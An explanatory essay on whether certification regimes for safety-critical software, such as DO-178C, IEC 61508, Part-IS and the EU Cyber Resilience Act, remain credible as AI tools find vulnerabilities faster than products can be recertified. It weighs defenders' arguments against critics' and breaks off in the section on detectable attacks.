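# Whether safety-critical software certification holds up against AI-discovered vulnerabilities

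## What a certificate for safety-critical software attests

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment. It runs flight controls, railway signals and the systems that shut down a chemical plant when pressure gets too high. In many of these industries, a manufacturer needs certification before the product goes into service. Certification is a formal finding, by or on behalf of an authority, that the product meets stated requirements. The finding rests mainly on process assurance, which is confidence based on how engineers specified, built, reviewed and tested the software. If the manufacturer later changes the software, the product must go through recertification, which is the analysis, testing and approval required before anyone may use the changed version under the certificate.

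The people who designed these certification regimes could assume that finding a security flaw in safety-critical software was slow work for a few specialists. AI tools now do that work much faster. People disagree about whether an approval based on a verified development process stays credible when the tools find flaws faster than the manufacturer can get the product reapproved. Some think certification still works, some think certificates stop being valid in practice even though the product has not changed, and others think authorities should renew approval continuously. The disagreement depends partly on what a certificate attests, which is best documented in aviation.

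### Process assurance under DO-178C

DO-178C, formally *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the standard for aircraft software. The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, publish it jointly. The first version appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software complies with the airworthiness rules, though an applicant may propose another way. An applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the software's level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

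Engineers determine the level through a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft. They work out what would happen if each function stopped, misbehaved or acted when it should not. The software's design assurance level (DAL), from A down to E, depends on the worst effect it could contribute to. Flight control computers are typically Level A. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

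| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independent checking | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30–33 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a small number of people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 69 | 18–21 | Decision |
| C | Major: much less safety margin, much more work for the crew | 62 | 5–8 | Statement |
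| D | Minor: slightly less margin, slightly more work | 26 | 2–5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives the totals and the coverage rules, and *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the same totals. Published counts of the independent objectives differ by three at every level. The higher counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools.

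An objective is a result that the applicant must demonstrate, such as "the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements" or "the executable code is robust to abnormal inputs". DO-178C largely leaves the choice of method to the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues count 71 objectives at Level A, 43 of which concern verification. Independent checking means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, so that one person's misreading of a requirement does not end up in both the code and the test. LDRA, another toolmaker, notes in its white paper *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification* that this person can work for the same company.

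*Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, a NASA presentation (Holloway, 2015), sorts the required records into five plans, three sets of standards for the developers to follow, six kinds of technical artifact (such as requirements, design and source code) and eight kinds of results and reports. The authority judges these records, which engineers call assurance evidence.

Traceability links the records. Each system requirement assigned to software must lead to one or more high-level software requirements, each of those to low-level requirements, and each of those to lines of source code. The links must also run the other way, so that every line of code has a requirement to justify it. Test cases link to the requirements too. Suppose an aircraft must never let its fuel pumps run dry. An auditor should be able to trace that requirement to the lines of code that stop the pump and to the recorded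 result of the test that exercised them, and to trace those lines back to the requirement.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they exercised. The measures get stricter as the level rises. In an invented example, the computer lets the pilot open the thrust reversers if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are turning or an override switch is on. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program, and one test where the answer is "yes" may be enough for this rule. Decision coverage also requires a test where the answer is "no". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the answer by itself. Four well-chosen tests are enough, while trying every combination would take eight.

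According to *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), code that no test reaches indicates a missing requirement or behaviour that nobody specified. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby argues that the MC/DC objective serves to make testing thorough, force the requirements to be almost as detailed as the code, and expose code that supposedly can never run. DO-178C's predecessor did not state these purposes, which makes it hard to judge whether a newer technique is a fair substitute.

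In the United States, much of the work of checking that the applicant did all this falls to Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ. They review the project at set stages. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but notes the counter-argument that insiders know the system better than outside reviewers and that the arrangement puts more people on oversight than the FAA could.

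### Why the software has no failure rate

Aviation rules limit how often a failure may happen according to its severity. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. Rushby reproduces a derivation of the first figure. Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total, and each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each. If none of these hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most roughly one in a billion per hour. A second derivation starts from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of them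 due to system failures. Dividing the rate of accidents from system failures among the same hundred conditions gives the same number.

The budget applies to a condition of the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control. Engineers can estimate the hardware's share of it because parts wear out at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. It fails whenever circumstances trigger a flaw, and only then. Testing cannot establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour either, because one computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. So DO-178C sets no failure probability for software. Its objectives concern whether the code does what the requirements specify, and higher levels have more objectives. Level A software has no demonstrated failure rate, though tables like the one from Rapita Systems can suggest a rate of 10⁻⁹ by printing failure rates beside the software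 levels.

That leaves what Rushby calls a conundrum. Why should more evidence of correctness make software fit for uses where failure must be rarer? His answer draws on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others. Suppose that software may be perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. More assurance raises the probability that it is. Then, with some corners cut:

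P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Industries focus on different terms of this product. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, set the first term to 1, and require enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than about one demand in a thousand. Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, set the second term to 1, and rely entirely on the development process to keep the first term low.

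### Safety integrity levels in industry

Outside aviation, the most general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electronic safety systems of all kinds. Its grades are the safety integrity levels (SIL), 1 to 4, and these do have numerical failure targets. The scale depends on how often the safety function operates. Some functions, like the shutdown system of a chemical reactor, sit idle until something goes wrong, and the standard measures them by their average probability of failing when needed. Others operate often or all the time, and the standard measures them by dangerous failures per hour.

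| Level | Probability of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shutdown function at SIL 3 must fail, on average, less than once per thousand times the plant needs it. The target applies to the complete function, from the sensor through the controller to the valve, and the calculation behind it covers random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 works much like DO-178C. It grades development and testing techniques by how strongly it recommends them at each level; MC/DC, for instance, is "highly recommended" at SIL 4. An industrial controller with a SIL 3 certificate thus has a calculated failure rate for its circuits and a documented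 process for its code. A separate family of standards, IEC 62443, covers protection against attack.

### The safety record of certified aircraft software

The best argument for process assurance is that aircraft rarely crash. Around 2012, Rushby reported that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Ground proximity warning systems, which depend on software, had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into a mountain. Such accidents had once caused half of all aviation deaths.

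He offers several explanations and credits the standard in only some of them. The industry investigates every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later rules. Passenger aircraft are similar and change in steps ten or twenty years apart, so one standard can fit them all and a slow committee can keep it up to date. Few companies write this kind of software. Most have long experience and take safety seriously, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus watch their suppliers closely. An industry that adopted DO-178C without these habits might not get the same results.

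Rushby also doubts that the process is as good as the crash record implies. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents, and the programs concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He therefore estimates the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software at perhaps one per ten million hours, or worse. Aircraft makers also test complete systems very heavily, although DO-178B (the version then in use) gave no formal credit for this. If that testing alone reduces the second term of the formula to less than one in a thousand, the process may deliver a probability of imperfection of only about one in ten thousand at Level A. Rushby presents these figures as rough estimates, but they are a long way from one in a billion.

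On his reading of the incident reports and anecdotal evidence, essentially all of the failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The process was good at making code match its specification but much worse at catching errors in the specification itself. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, came after his paper and fit the pattern. In each, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, as specified. Software has now played a part in passenger crashes, though it is still hard to find one that began with a coding mistake.

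Rushby's evidence concerns DO-178B, which had 66 objectives at Level A. It probably also applies to DO-178C, because the committee set out to revise the standard "without raising the bar", according to Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012). A bigger problem is that nobody has compared certified aircraft software with uncertified software. Aircraft makers do not publish their internal defect data, and no airline flies uncertified software that could serve as a control. Graydon and Holloway of NASA write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, yet little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. Rushby similarly concludes that the approach seems to work rather well, but that it is not known exactly how well, or why.

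### What a certificate does not claim

*Explicate '78* (2018), which NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon wrote for the FAA, makes explicit the reasoning behind DO-178C. It presents a structured argument for each level, with conclusions, premises and evidence. At Level D, the simplest case, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. The two supporting premises are that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and that the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. A second argument is that the planning, checking and record-keeping were good enough to justify believing the evidence.

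Both premises are about correctness, and Holloway and Graydon point out that the step from correctness to a conclusion about safety is not valid in general. It holds in aviation on the assumption that a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. If that process missed a hazard or gave the software too low a level, developers can follow DO-178C faithfully and still correctly implement a dangerous specification.

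A certificate does not establish that the code is free of flaws. At Level D, the applicant does not have to supply the source code as evidence. The certificate also applies only to the setting in which the software was assessed. The FAA approves complete aircraft and engines because, as Rushby explains, many hazards arise from interactions between systems that seemed separate, so a component that was safe in one aircraft may not be safe in another.

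The certificate also does not cover protection against deliberate attack. DO-178C sets up processes to minimise errors people make in design, coding and verification, according to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024). Separate aircraft security standards, with their own assurance levels, cover deliberate threats. An aircraft may well have been through both kinds of assessment, but a Level A finding for its software comes from the safety assessment.

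### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineering deals with accidental failures, while security deals with deliberate ones. A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a flight computer has a flaw that only one very unusual sequence of radio data can trigger. Noise and ordinary traffic would produce that sequence by chance once in a trillion flight hours, which is a thousandth of the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would encounter the sequence by chance about once in 33,000 years. A safety engineer who knew of the flaw could reasonably call it negligible as an accident.

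If someone else learns the sequence and has a transmitter whose signals the aircraft will accept, the trillion hours no longer matter, because the attacker chooses when to send the sequence. The attacker can also send it to many aircraft on the same afternoon. This violates a second assumption, often made in safety calculations, that failures in different aircraft, or in duplicate computers on one aircraft, are independent.

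A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a system do something it should not, and an exploit is a working means of using it. Many flaws are not vulnerabilities, because no attacker can reach them or because reaching them achieves nothing. Some vulnerabilities do not threaten safety. For example, one might let an attacker read maintenance data from a controller but not affect the machine it controls.

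Rushby's formula is about accidents, but it also helps to show what an attacker changes. The second term, the chance that imperfect software fails, is small in normal operation because flaws that survive testing tend to be ones that ordinary events seldom trigger. An attacker who can reach such a flaw pushes that term towards 1. Once a researcher or an AI tool has found a dangerous flaw, the first term, the probability that the software is imperfect, rises from an estimate such as one in ten thousand to 1. Both terms can therefore become large without any change to the program. The formula may even understate the risk, because engineers judge perfection against the conditions they expect in service, and those may not have included hostile input.

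Process assurance still has some value against attackers, because code that does only what its requirements specify and copes with abnormal inputs gives them less to exploit. The crash record can't settle how much less, because it mostly dates from a time when few people were trying to break aircraft software and even fewer had the means.

### Approval on one date

Such a certificate gives point-in-time assurance, meaning that the authority approves one fixed version on the evidence available on one date. This makes sense for accidents, because the program does not wear out, and turbulence and lightning are much the same as when the engineers assessed them. But what attackers know about the program can change in a day. Under the alternative, continuous assurance, approval stays valid only while somebody keeps the evidence about the product, its maker or its threats up to date.

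The practical difference shows up in exposure time, the period from the discovery of a vulnerability until the affected equipment is fixed or protected. Suppose a tool finds a vulnerability in a certified controller in January. Programmers correct it within a week, but the manufacturer then needs until October to repeat the tests, update the traces and obtain approval, and operators take until the following March to install the new version. The exposure time is fourteen months. Operators can shorten it by putting a compensating control around the old version, such as cutting the controller off from outside networks. A faster discovery tool doesn't shorten the nine months of recertification or the five of installation, but it does increase the number of vulnerabilities awaiting fixes at the same time.

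## The case that certification still works

Supporters of the present system can accept that AI tools will quickly find flaws in certified software. They argue that certification never depended on software being free of flaws. Approved equipment has barriers around it, authorities can order corrections after approval, and security rules already require companies to plan for whatever attacker they face. If this holds, faster discovery gives the system more work but does not discredit it. Regulators, auditors and manufacturers have each defended parts of this argument.

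### Flaws in approved software

DO-178C does not require flawless code, and Rushby's evidence suggests that aircraft can have a good safety record even when their software contains flaws. On this view, when an AI tool finds another flaw, it is one the certification authority always expected to be there.

A critic can answer that a claim has little value if no discovery could contradict it. Passengers take a certificate as evidence that the aircraft is safe, and a flaw that an attacker can reach is relevant to that safety whatever the certification objectives are. Defenders reply that protection against attack is assessed separately. In the United States, that assessment works through special conditions, extra requirements that the FAA writes for one aircraft design when the general rules do not cover a new feature, such as an onboard network.

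*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit the Government Accountability Office (GAO) released to Congress in July, describes the procedure. The manufacturer assesses the security risks, and FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture. The manufacturer must reduce each risk to the FAA's satisfaction and test the protections on a prototype. Where a protection depends on the airline, the airline must run a network security programme for the aircraft that includes a yearly review of new threats. So this part of the approval does not rest only on a one-time assessment.

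On this account, a flaw that a researcher later finds in the flight software matters only if attackers can get past the protections and reach it. The reply is fair, but it makes the certificate's credibility depend on the protections around the code.

### Separation and redundancy

An attacker who wants to endanger an aircraft has to know of a flaw, reach the computer that contains it, produce a dangerous effect, and do so in a way that the crew cannot correct. With each probability conditional on the steps before it:

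P(harm) = P(knows a flaw) × P(reaches it) × P(dangerous effect) × P(crew cannot recover)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four values are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10. Then 1 attempt in 10 million succeeds. If AI tools make it certain that the attacker knows a flaw, the figure rises to 1 in 100,000, and it can rise further only if another value also changes.

Separation keeps the chance of reaching the flaw low. Designers put flight controls and passenger entertainment on different networks, and the International Civil Aviation Organization lists network separation among its protective measures, as quoted by the training company Sassofia (2025). Redundancy helps the crew recover, provided the backup does not share the flaw. Identical backup computers therefore add little, but a pilot or an independent instrument can help, as can a mechanical relief valve in a chemical plant.

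A recently demonstrated attack on the Boeing 737's avionics tested both defences. *Researchers Demonstrate 60-Second 737 Avionics Attack* (Ryan, 2026) reports that researchers from the University of California San Diego and Oberlin College showed that someone with brief physical access to a parked aircraft could falsify its flight plan and the figures used in its takeoff calculations. The attack could also hide some signs of the change from the pilots. The team used a test rig of genuine 737 parts rather than an aircraft, and had first told Boeing of the problem in 2020.

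Boeing replied that its "layers of protection", in the aircraft and around it, "significantly limit the feasibility and risk of real-world attacks". The researchers acknowledged that pilots could take manual control and that other displays would still show some correct information. They also said an attack would need planning, technical knowledge and access to the aircraft. An AI tool might supply the technical knowledge, but an attacker would still have to get through airport security to reach the aircraft.

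However, Boeing's statement includes no figures that an outsider could check. Manual control also works better against a false flight plan than against a false takeoff figure, because the crew must notice the false figure before manual control can help.

Separation also weakens as aircraft become more connected. Atlantic Council's *Aviation cybersecurity* (2019) described a growing number of ways into aircraft systems, which made the risk hard even to assess. GAO's July audit found that avionics, the electronics crews use to fly and navigate, increasingly exchange data with systems on the ground. Some aircraft, for instance, now receive flight plans and weather reports over a data link.

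A second GAO audit, published in September and also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), found that the applications pilots and controllers use to exchange text messages are vulnerable to interception and forgery. An attacker could, for example, send a false clearance cancellation. A barrier between networks does not stop a forged message, because the message arrives through a channel that is supposed to be open.

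Defenders can reply that crews can query a suspicious message by voice. Defenders can also argue that a new connection changes the design, which gives the authority a chance to demand protections. That argument is stronger for new equipment than for the messaging applications, which are already in service. GAO recommended that the FAA plan stronger authentication for those applications, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

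### Corrections after approval

After approving a product, an authority can still issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft type. According to GAO, the FAA also uses a process called Monitor Safety-Analyze Data to study reported safety problems, including possible attacks, and to choose corrective actions and check that they worked.

Critics point out that a directive does not fix a flaw or produce the new test evidence, and that if AI tools find many flaws at once, the same engineers and officials have to deal with all of them.

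Defenders of certification can answer that most flaws need no urgent order. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises moving resources from finding vulnerabilities to deciding which ones matter. It also expects more frequent patches to interrupt service more often. A flaw behind an effective barrier can wait for the next planned update, while a compensating control covers a more dangerous one. This works only if somebody correctly judges which flaws an attacker can reach, and checks again when the system's connections change.

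### Part-IS and the stronger attacker

Part-IS, the EU's set of information-security rules for aviation organisations, is the best example of a regime that can adjust to a new kind of attacker. One of its two regulations, Delegated Regulation 2022/1645, covers airport operators and companies that design or build aircraft. The other, Implementing Regulation 2023/203, covers airlines, maintenance companies, training organisations, air traffic service providers and the organisations that manage continuing airworthiness, which means keeping an aircraft safe after its design is approved.

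The first regulation took effect on 16 October 2025 and the second on 22 February 2026, according to EASA's *FAQ n.139292*. The second also sets requirements for the authorities themselves. Some organisations are exempt, such as maintenance companies that work only under the rules for light aircraft, as EASA's *Information Security (Part-IS)* explains. A foreign airline does not come under Part-IS merely by flying to Europe, according to OPSGROUP's *EASA new rule for operators in Europe*.

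Each organisation must run an information security management system to find and reduce security risks that could affect aviation safety, and to detect and handle incidents. The system needs a security policy, risk assessments and internal compliance checks. The organisation must update the risk assessment when the knowledge behind it changes, and report serious incidents and vulnerabilities to the competent authority. EASA specifies that this reporting requirement applies even to organisations already following other security rules, and that the authority verifies compliance.

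A hypothetical airline assesses a ground computer that loads data into its aircraft. In 2024 it assumes that an attack would take a specialist team several months, so it rates an attack as unlikely and accepts the risk. By 2026 an AI agent can do the same work in days. The possible harm is the same, but the airline now rates an attack as likely and can no longer accept the risk. Part-IS needs no amendment for the airline to reassess the risk and respond, for instance by cutting the computer off from the internet, checking the data by a second route or demanding a fix from the supplier.

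Davide Martini, a cybersecurity specialist at EASA, applied this reasoning to AI in *Agentic AI*, posted on the agency's community site on 23 July 2026. Martini (2026) writes that agentic AI systems, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, can find vulnerabilities, adapt attacks, move between networks and keep trying until they succeed. Small teams may soon be able to do what only well-funded organisations could before.

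Martini nevertheless calls agentic AI mainly a "capability multiplier" rather than a new category of threat. Because Part-IS is already risk-based, organisations should revisit their assumptions instead of waiting for a new framework. The post lists six:

- attacker capability
- exploitation speed
- trust in the supply chain
- the integrity of operational information
- the resilience of safety barriers
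- detection and response times

The post is best read as an expert's informed opinion, not as an official position of EASA. Martini is an insider, listed as Senior Expert in aviation cybersecurity in a 2024 EASA presentation, *Cybersecurity in Aviation and ATM insights*. EASA created the community and describes it as a place where the agency shares information. But the post appears under Martini's own name, and nothing in EASA's *Terms and conditions* for the site makes members' posts agency policy. EASA's *Copyright, Disclaimer and Confidentiality* also says that website material outside the agency's Official Publication is not necessarily complete, accurate or up to date.

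Its list also counts against the view it supports. An AI agent that can move between networks raises the chance of reaching a flaw as well as the chance of knowing about one. In the illustration above, a tenfold increase in the chance of reaching the flaw would bring the figure to one in 10,000. The resilience of barriers and the speed of response help make certification credible, and Martini tells organisations to recheck them.

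A further objection is that Part-IS governs organisations, while a type certificate concerns a design. OPSGROUP describes Part-IS as a management system rule and "not a new avionics requirement". EASA (2023) treated product security and organisational security as separate areas of work. An airline can revise its risk assessment in an afternoon, but if the only remedy is new flight software, the manufacturer must still have it recertified.

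Defenders of certification can point to the rule that an organisation that learns of a serious vulnerability in an aircraft system must report it to both the authority and the holder of the design approval. Both then know that the design may need attention, though the rule does not make the correction any faster.

Other European bodies give similar advice. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* (2026) recommends familiar measures such as layered defences and early detection. The *Open Letter on the Emergence of “Mythos”-Class AI Cyber Capabilities* (2026) from ACI EUROPE, the airports' association, calls the new tools a significant evolution in risk but asks suppliers for well-known protections, including separated networks. These recommendations mostly concern ordinary computer networks, where a patch seldom needs an aviation authority's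 approval. The European Commission (2026) considers the EU's cyber laws robust to new threats "if implemented effectively", but it is hard to tell from the text of a rule whether that condition is met.

### The practices behind GAO's finding

GAO's July audit is the most direct official support for the American system. GAO found that the FAA's current special conditions, together with a security rule the FAA proposed in 2024, align with all seven practices GAO had identified for protecting avionics. The finding covers the proposed rule only if the FAA adopts it unchanged.

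The practices form a cycle. The organisation defines the system, sets the level of security it needs given the threats, chooses protective measures, implements them, assesses whether they work, records the results, decides whether to approve the system, then monitors it and reassesses it after modifications. GAO compiled the practices from three documents: an aircraft security standard that RTCA published in 2014, a US government risk framework from 2018, and a 2022 standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials.

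GAO's auditors compared these practices with the FAA's written rules and procedures and did not test any avionics, so the finding concerns how the FAA says it certifies aircraft. The comparison is also partly circular. The FAA already accepts aircraft security standards from RTCA and the American Society for Testing and Materials as a way to comply with special conditions, so a process built around those standards was likely to match them.

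The documents predate today's AI tools, but defenders point out that the cycle is not specific to any particular attacker. A manufacturer that follows it properly has to consider AI tools when it identifies threats, as it would any other new capability.

Industry comments in the audit do not settle the matter either. GAO heard from 11 companies and organisations, which it does not treat as a representative sample, and its discussion of certification practices includes none of their comments. Their criticism mostly concerned the Transportation Security Administration, whose role in aviation cybersecurity several found unclear. They welcomed a 2024 law that gave the FAA sole authority to regulate civil aircraft cybersecurity.

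The same audit shows how far actual operations can depart from written procedure. The FAA's handbook for approving its own computer systems, including those for air traffic control, also aligned with every practice. Yet of the eight systems GAO examined, only one had a current security assessment, and two were operating though they had never received an initial authorisation. Another 35 air traffic systems still lacked near-real-time monitoring for attacks. FDD (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a separate audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found outdated security baselines and poor tracking of known weaknesses among 45 high-impact FAA systems.

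Defenders can fairly object that these are the FAA's own ground systems, so the agency was supervising itself. When it certifies an aircraft, it checks somebody else's work and can refuse approval. Eight systems are also a small sample. In ClearanceJobs' *Government watchdog warned more needs to be done with commercial airplane security* (2026), Doc McConnell, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency who now works for a security company, advised against drawing firm conclusions about aircraft security from the audit. His advice applies to the favourable finding too. Nobody has published an equivalent check of whether security procedures are followed for certified aircraft in service.

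### The absence of reported attacks

GAO also noted that there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics. Its earlier audit, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), found the same for the computer systems of commercial aircraft. The FAA's safety process received three reports of cyber-related problems, and officials attributed none of them to deliberate interference.

This record gives a rough upper limit on the rate of successful attacks. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, or about 96 million in six years. The limit would therefore be about one in 32 million flights if every successful attack came to light, or about one in 3.2 million if only one in ten did.

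Nobody knows the true share. GAO's September audit found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all radio-based threats, such as jamming and false signals, in real time. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to set up regular screening of aircraft software for signs of compromise, which suggests this screening was not yet routine. The count also depends on definitions, since the FAA's category of deliberate electronic interference leaves out jamming.

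Defenders of certification reply that aviation investigates accidents and incidents unusually thoroughly, so an attack that disturbed a flight would probably leave some trace. That is a good reason to doubt that many damaging attacks have gone unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence against intrusions that have not yet affected a flight.

Motive is harder to assess. Criminals can make money more easily by locking an airline's office computers than by interfering with its aircraft, and a state that can attack avionics may be saving the ability for a war. The calculation also assumes that attackers will behave as they did before. Their record would become a poor guide if AI tools gave the necessary skill to more people who already have a reason to attack an aircraft.

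## The case that certificates lapse while the product stays the same

Defenders of certification see each newly found flaw as more work for a certification system that still functions. Critics reply that an approval can become a poor guide to a product's security even if the product never changes, because that security depends partly on what attackers can do. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) presents a detailed version of this argument. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security tools. He writes about the EU's general law on product security, which does not cover certified aircraft, so the argument would need to be reworked before it applied to them.

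### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for most hardware and software products sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The EU's law database lists the act as changed since its adoption, but the 2027 date still stands, according to Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

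Like DO-178C, the CRA does not require flawless software. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, design it accordingly and document the result. When the product goes on the market, it must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning known vulnerabilities that an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. The manufacturer then declares that the product conforms and attaches the CE marking. Manufacturers check conformity themselves for most products, but an independent body must check higher-risk ones such as firewalls.

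After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product's security regularly and supply free updates. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Manufacturers that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers have to report a vulnerability only once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it in a system without the owner's consent. The duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher or an AI tool has found but no attacker has used. Mayoral-Vilches interprets the act as requiring manufacturers to assess conformity at market entry and again only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose.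 Products sold before 11 December 2027 come under the full act only if they are substantially modified after that date, although the reporting duty already applies to them.

### Four premises and landscape validity

Mayoral-Vilches argues that this design works only while four things about the world remain true. The act does not state any of them.

1. Finding an exploitable vulnerability takes scarce human skill, so people find only a small and slowly growing share of the flaws that exist.
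2. A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable vulnerabilities on the day it goes on sale, and that knowledge stays roughly right for some time.
3. Exploitation is a rare and distinct event that somebody can detect.
4. Manufacturers can fix a vulnerability before attackers make use of it.

He judges the act's requirements by their "landscape validity". A certificate has landscape validity if the security found at market entry remains a good approximation of the product's security for as long as people rely on the certificate. A requirement "bends" if AI tools strain this validity but manufacturers can restore it by setting better priorities. It "breaks" if the tools remove the premise that gave the certificate its meaning, so repeating the same process doesn't help.

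Suppose a controller goes on sale with 40 exploitable flaws that nobody knows about. If specialists find one a year, they will find ten over a ten-year service life. If AI tools arrive after the first year and find two a month, people will know about all 40 before the end of the third year. It is still true that the controller had no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it went on sale, but that is no longer much use to its owner. The definition does not specify how many discoveries make the approximation a bad one, so two people could reasonably disagree about whether the certificate was still valid halfway through the second year.

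Mayoral-Vilches gives a verdict on nine parts of the CRA.

| CRA requirement | Premise it depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vulnerabilities according to risk | 1 | Bends |
| Report within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days | 1 | Bends |
| Coordinate disclosure with people who find flaws | 1 and 2 | Bends, may break |
| Support the product for a set period | 4 | Bends, may break |
| Report only actively exploited vulnerabilities | 3 | Breaks |
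| Sell without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 2 | Breaks |
| Fix vulnerabilities without delay | 4 | Breaks |
| Assess conformity once, at market entry | 2 | Breaks |
| Reassess only after a substantial modification | 2 | Breaks |

### Scarce discovery

AI tools make flaws easier to find. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the CRA can handle this because it was never based on the assumption that manufacturers would pursue every flaw. If a tool reports 500 possible flaws in a product instead of 20, the manufacturer has far more sorting to do, but it is the same kind of work. An authority checking that work would ask whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, whether they could reach it in the product as sold, whether an effective mitigation existed, and whether the manufacturer had set reasonable priorities and recorded them.

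He adds that the tools don't have to be very good to cause this flood, because one that finds a real flaw in one of every five attempts would overwhelm a human team if it ran all the time. He also warns that the standard scores for ranking vulnerabilities have become worse at predicting which ones attackers will use. He largely agrees with the defenders of certification that the hard part will be deciding which flaws matter.

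### Knowable flaws

He thinks the second premise fails because a flaw unknown at the assessment can be found a week later for around $100 per attempt. His example is an ordinary internet-connected camera whose software never changes. A new attack tool then makes the camera easy to exploit. Because nobody has modified the camera, the reassessment rule does not apply and the declaration of conformity remains in place.

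The certificate was useful partly because the camera's flaw was hard to find, which protected the owner. When such flaws become easier to find, people can infer less from the certificate, although it remains true. "Lapse" is therefore a loose word, since the legal statement does not expire. One objection is that there were always more flaws than people knew about, so the camera was exploitable on the day it went on sale and anybody who took the CE marking as proof of security was already mistaken. This is right about what the certificate means, but it leaves out the protection the owner had while the flaw was hard to find.

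Mayoral-Vilches also draws on George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell secure products from insecure ones will not pay more for security, so manufacturers have little reason to invest in it. The CE marking is supposed to solve this by signaling to buyers that a product is secure. He argues that a marking that no longer matches the product's quality is worse than none, because it shifts risk to the buyers least able to see it. His argument depends on how much buyers rely on the marking when they decide what to protect, and he offers no evidence that they do.

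### Detectable attacks and timely fixes

On the third premise, Mayoral-Vilches argues that automated tools will attack every exposed product continuously. Evidence of exploitation will then be found on all of them or, if AI-run attacks leave fainter traces, on none. In both cases, authorities will no longer learn anything useful from mandatory reports of "actively exploited" vulnerabilities.

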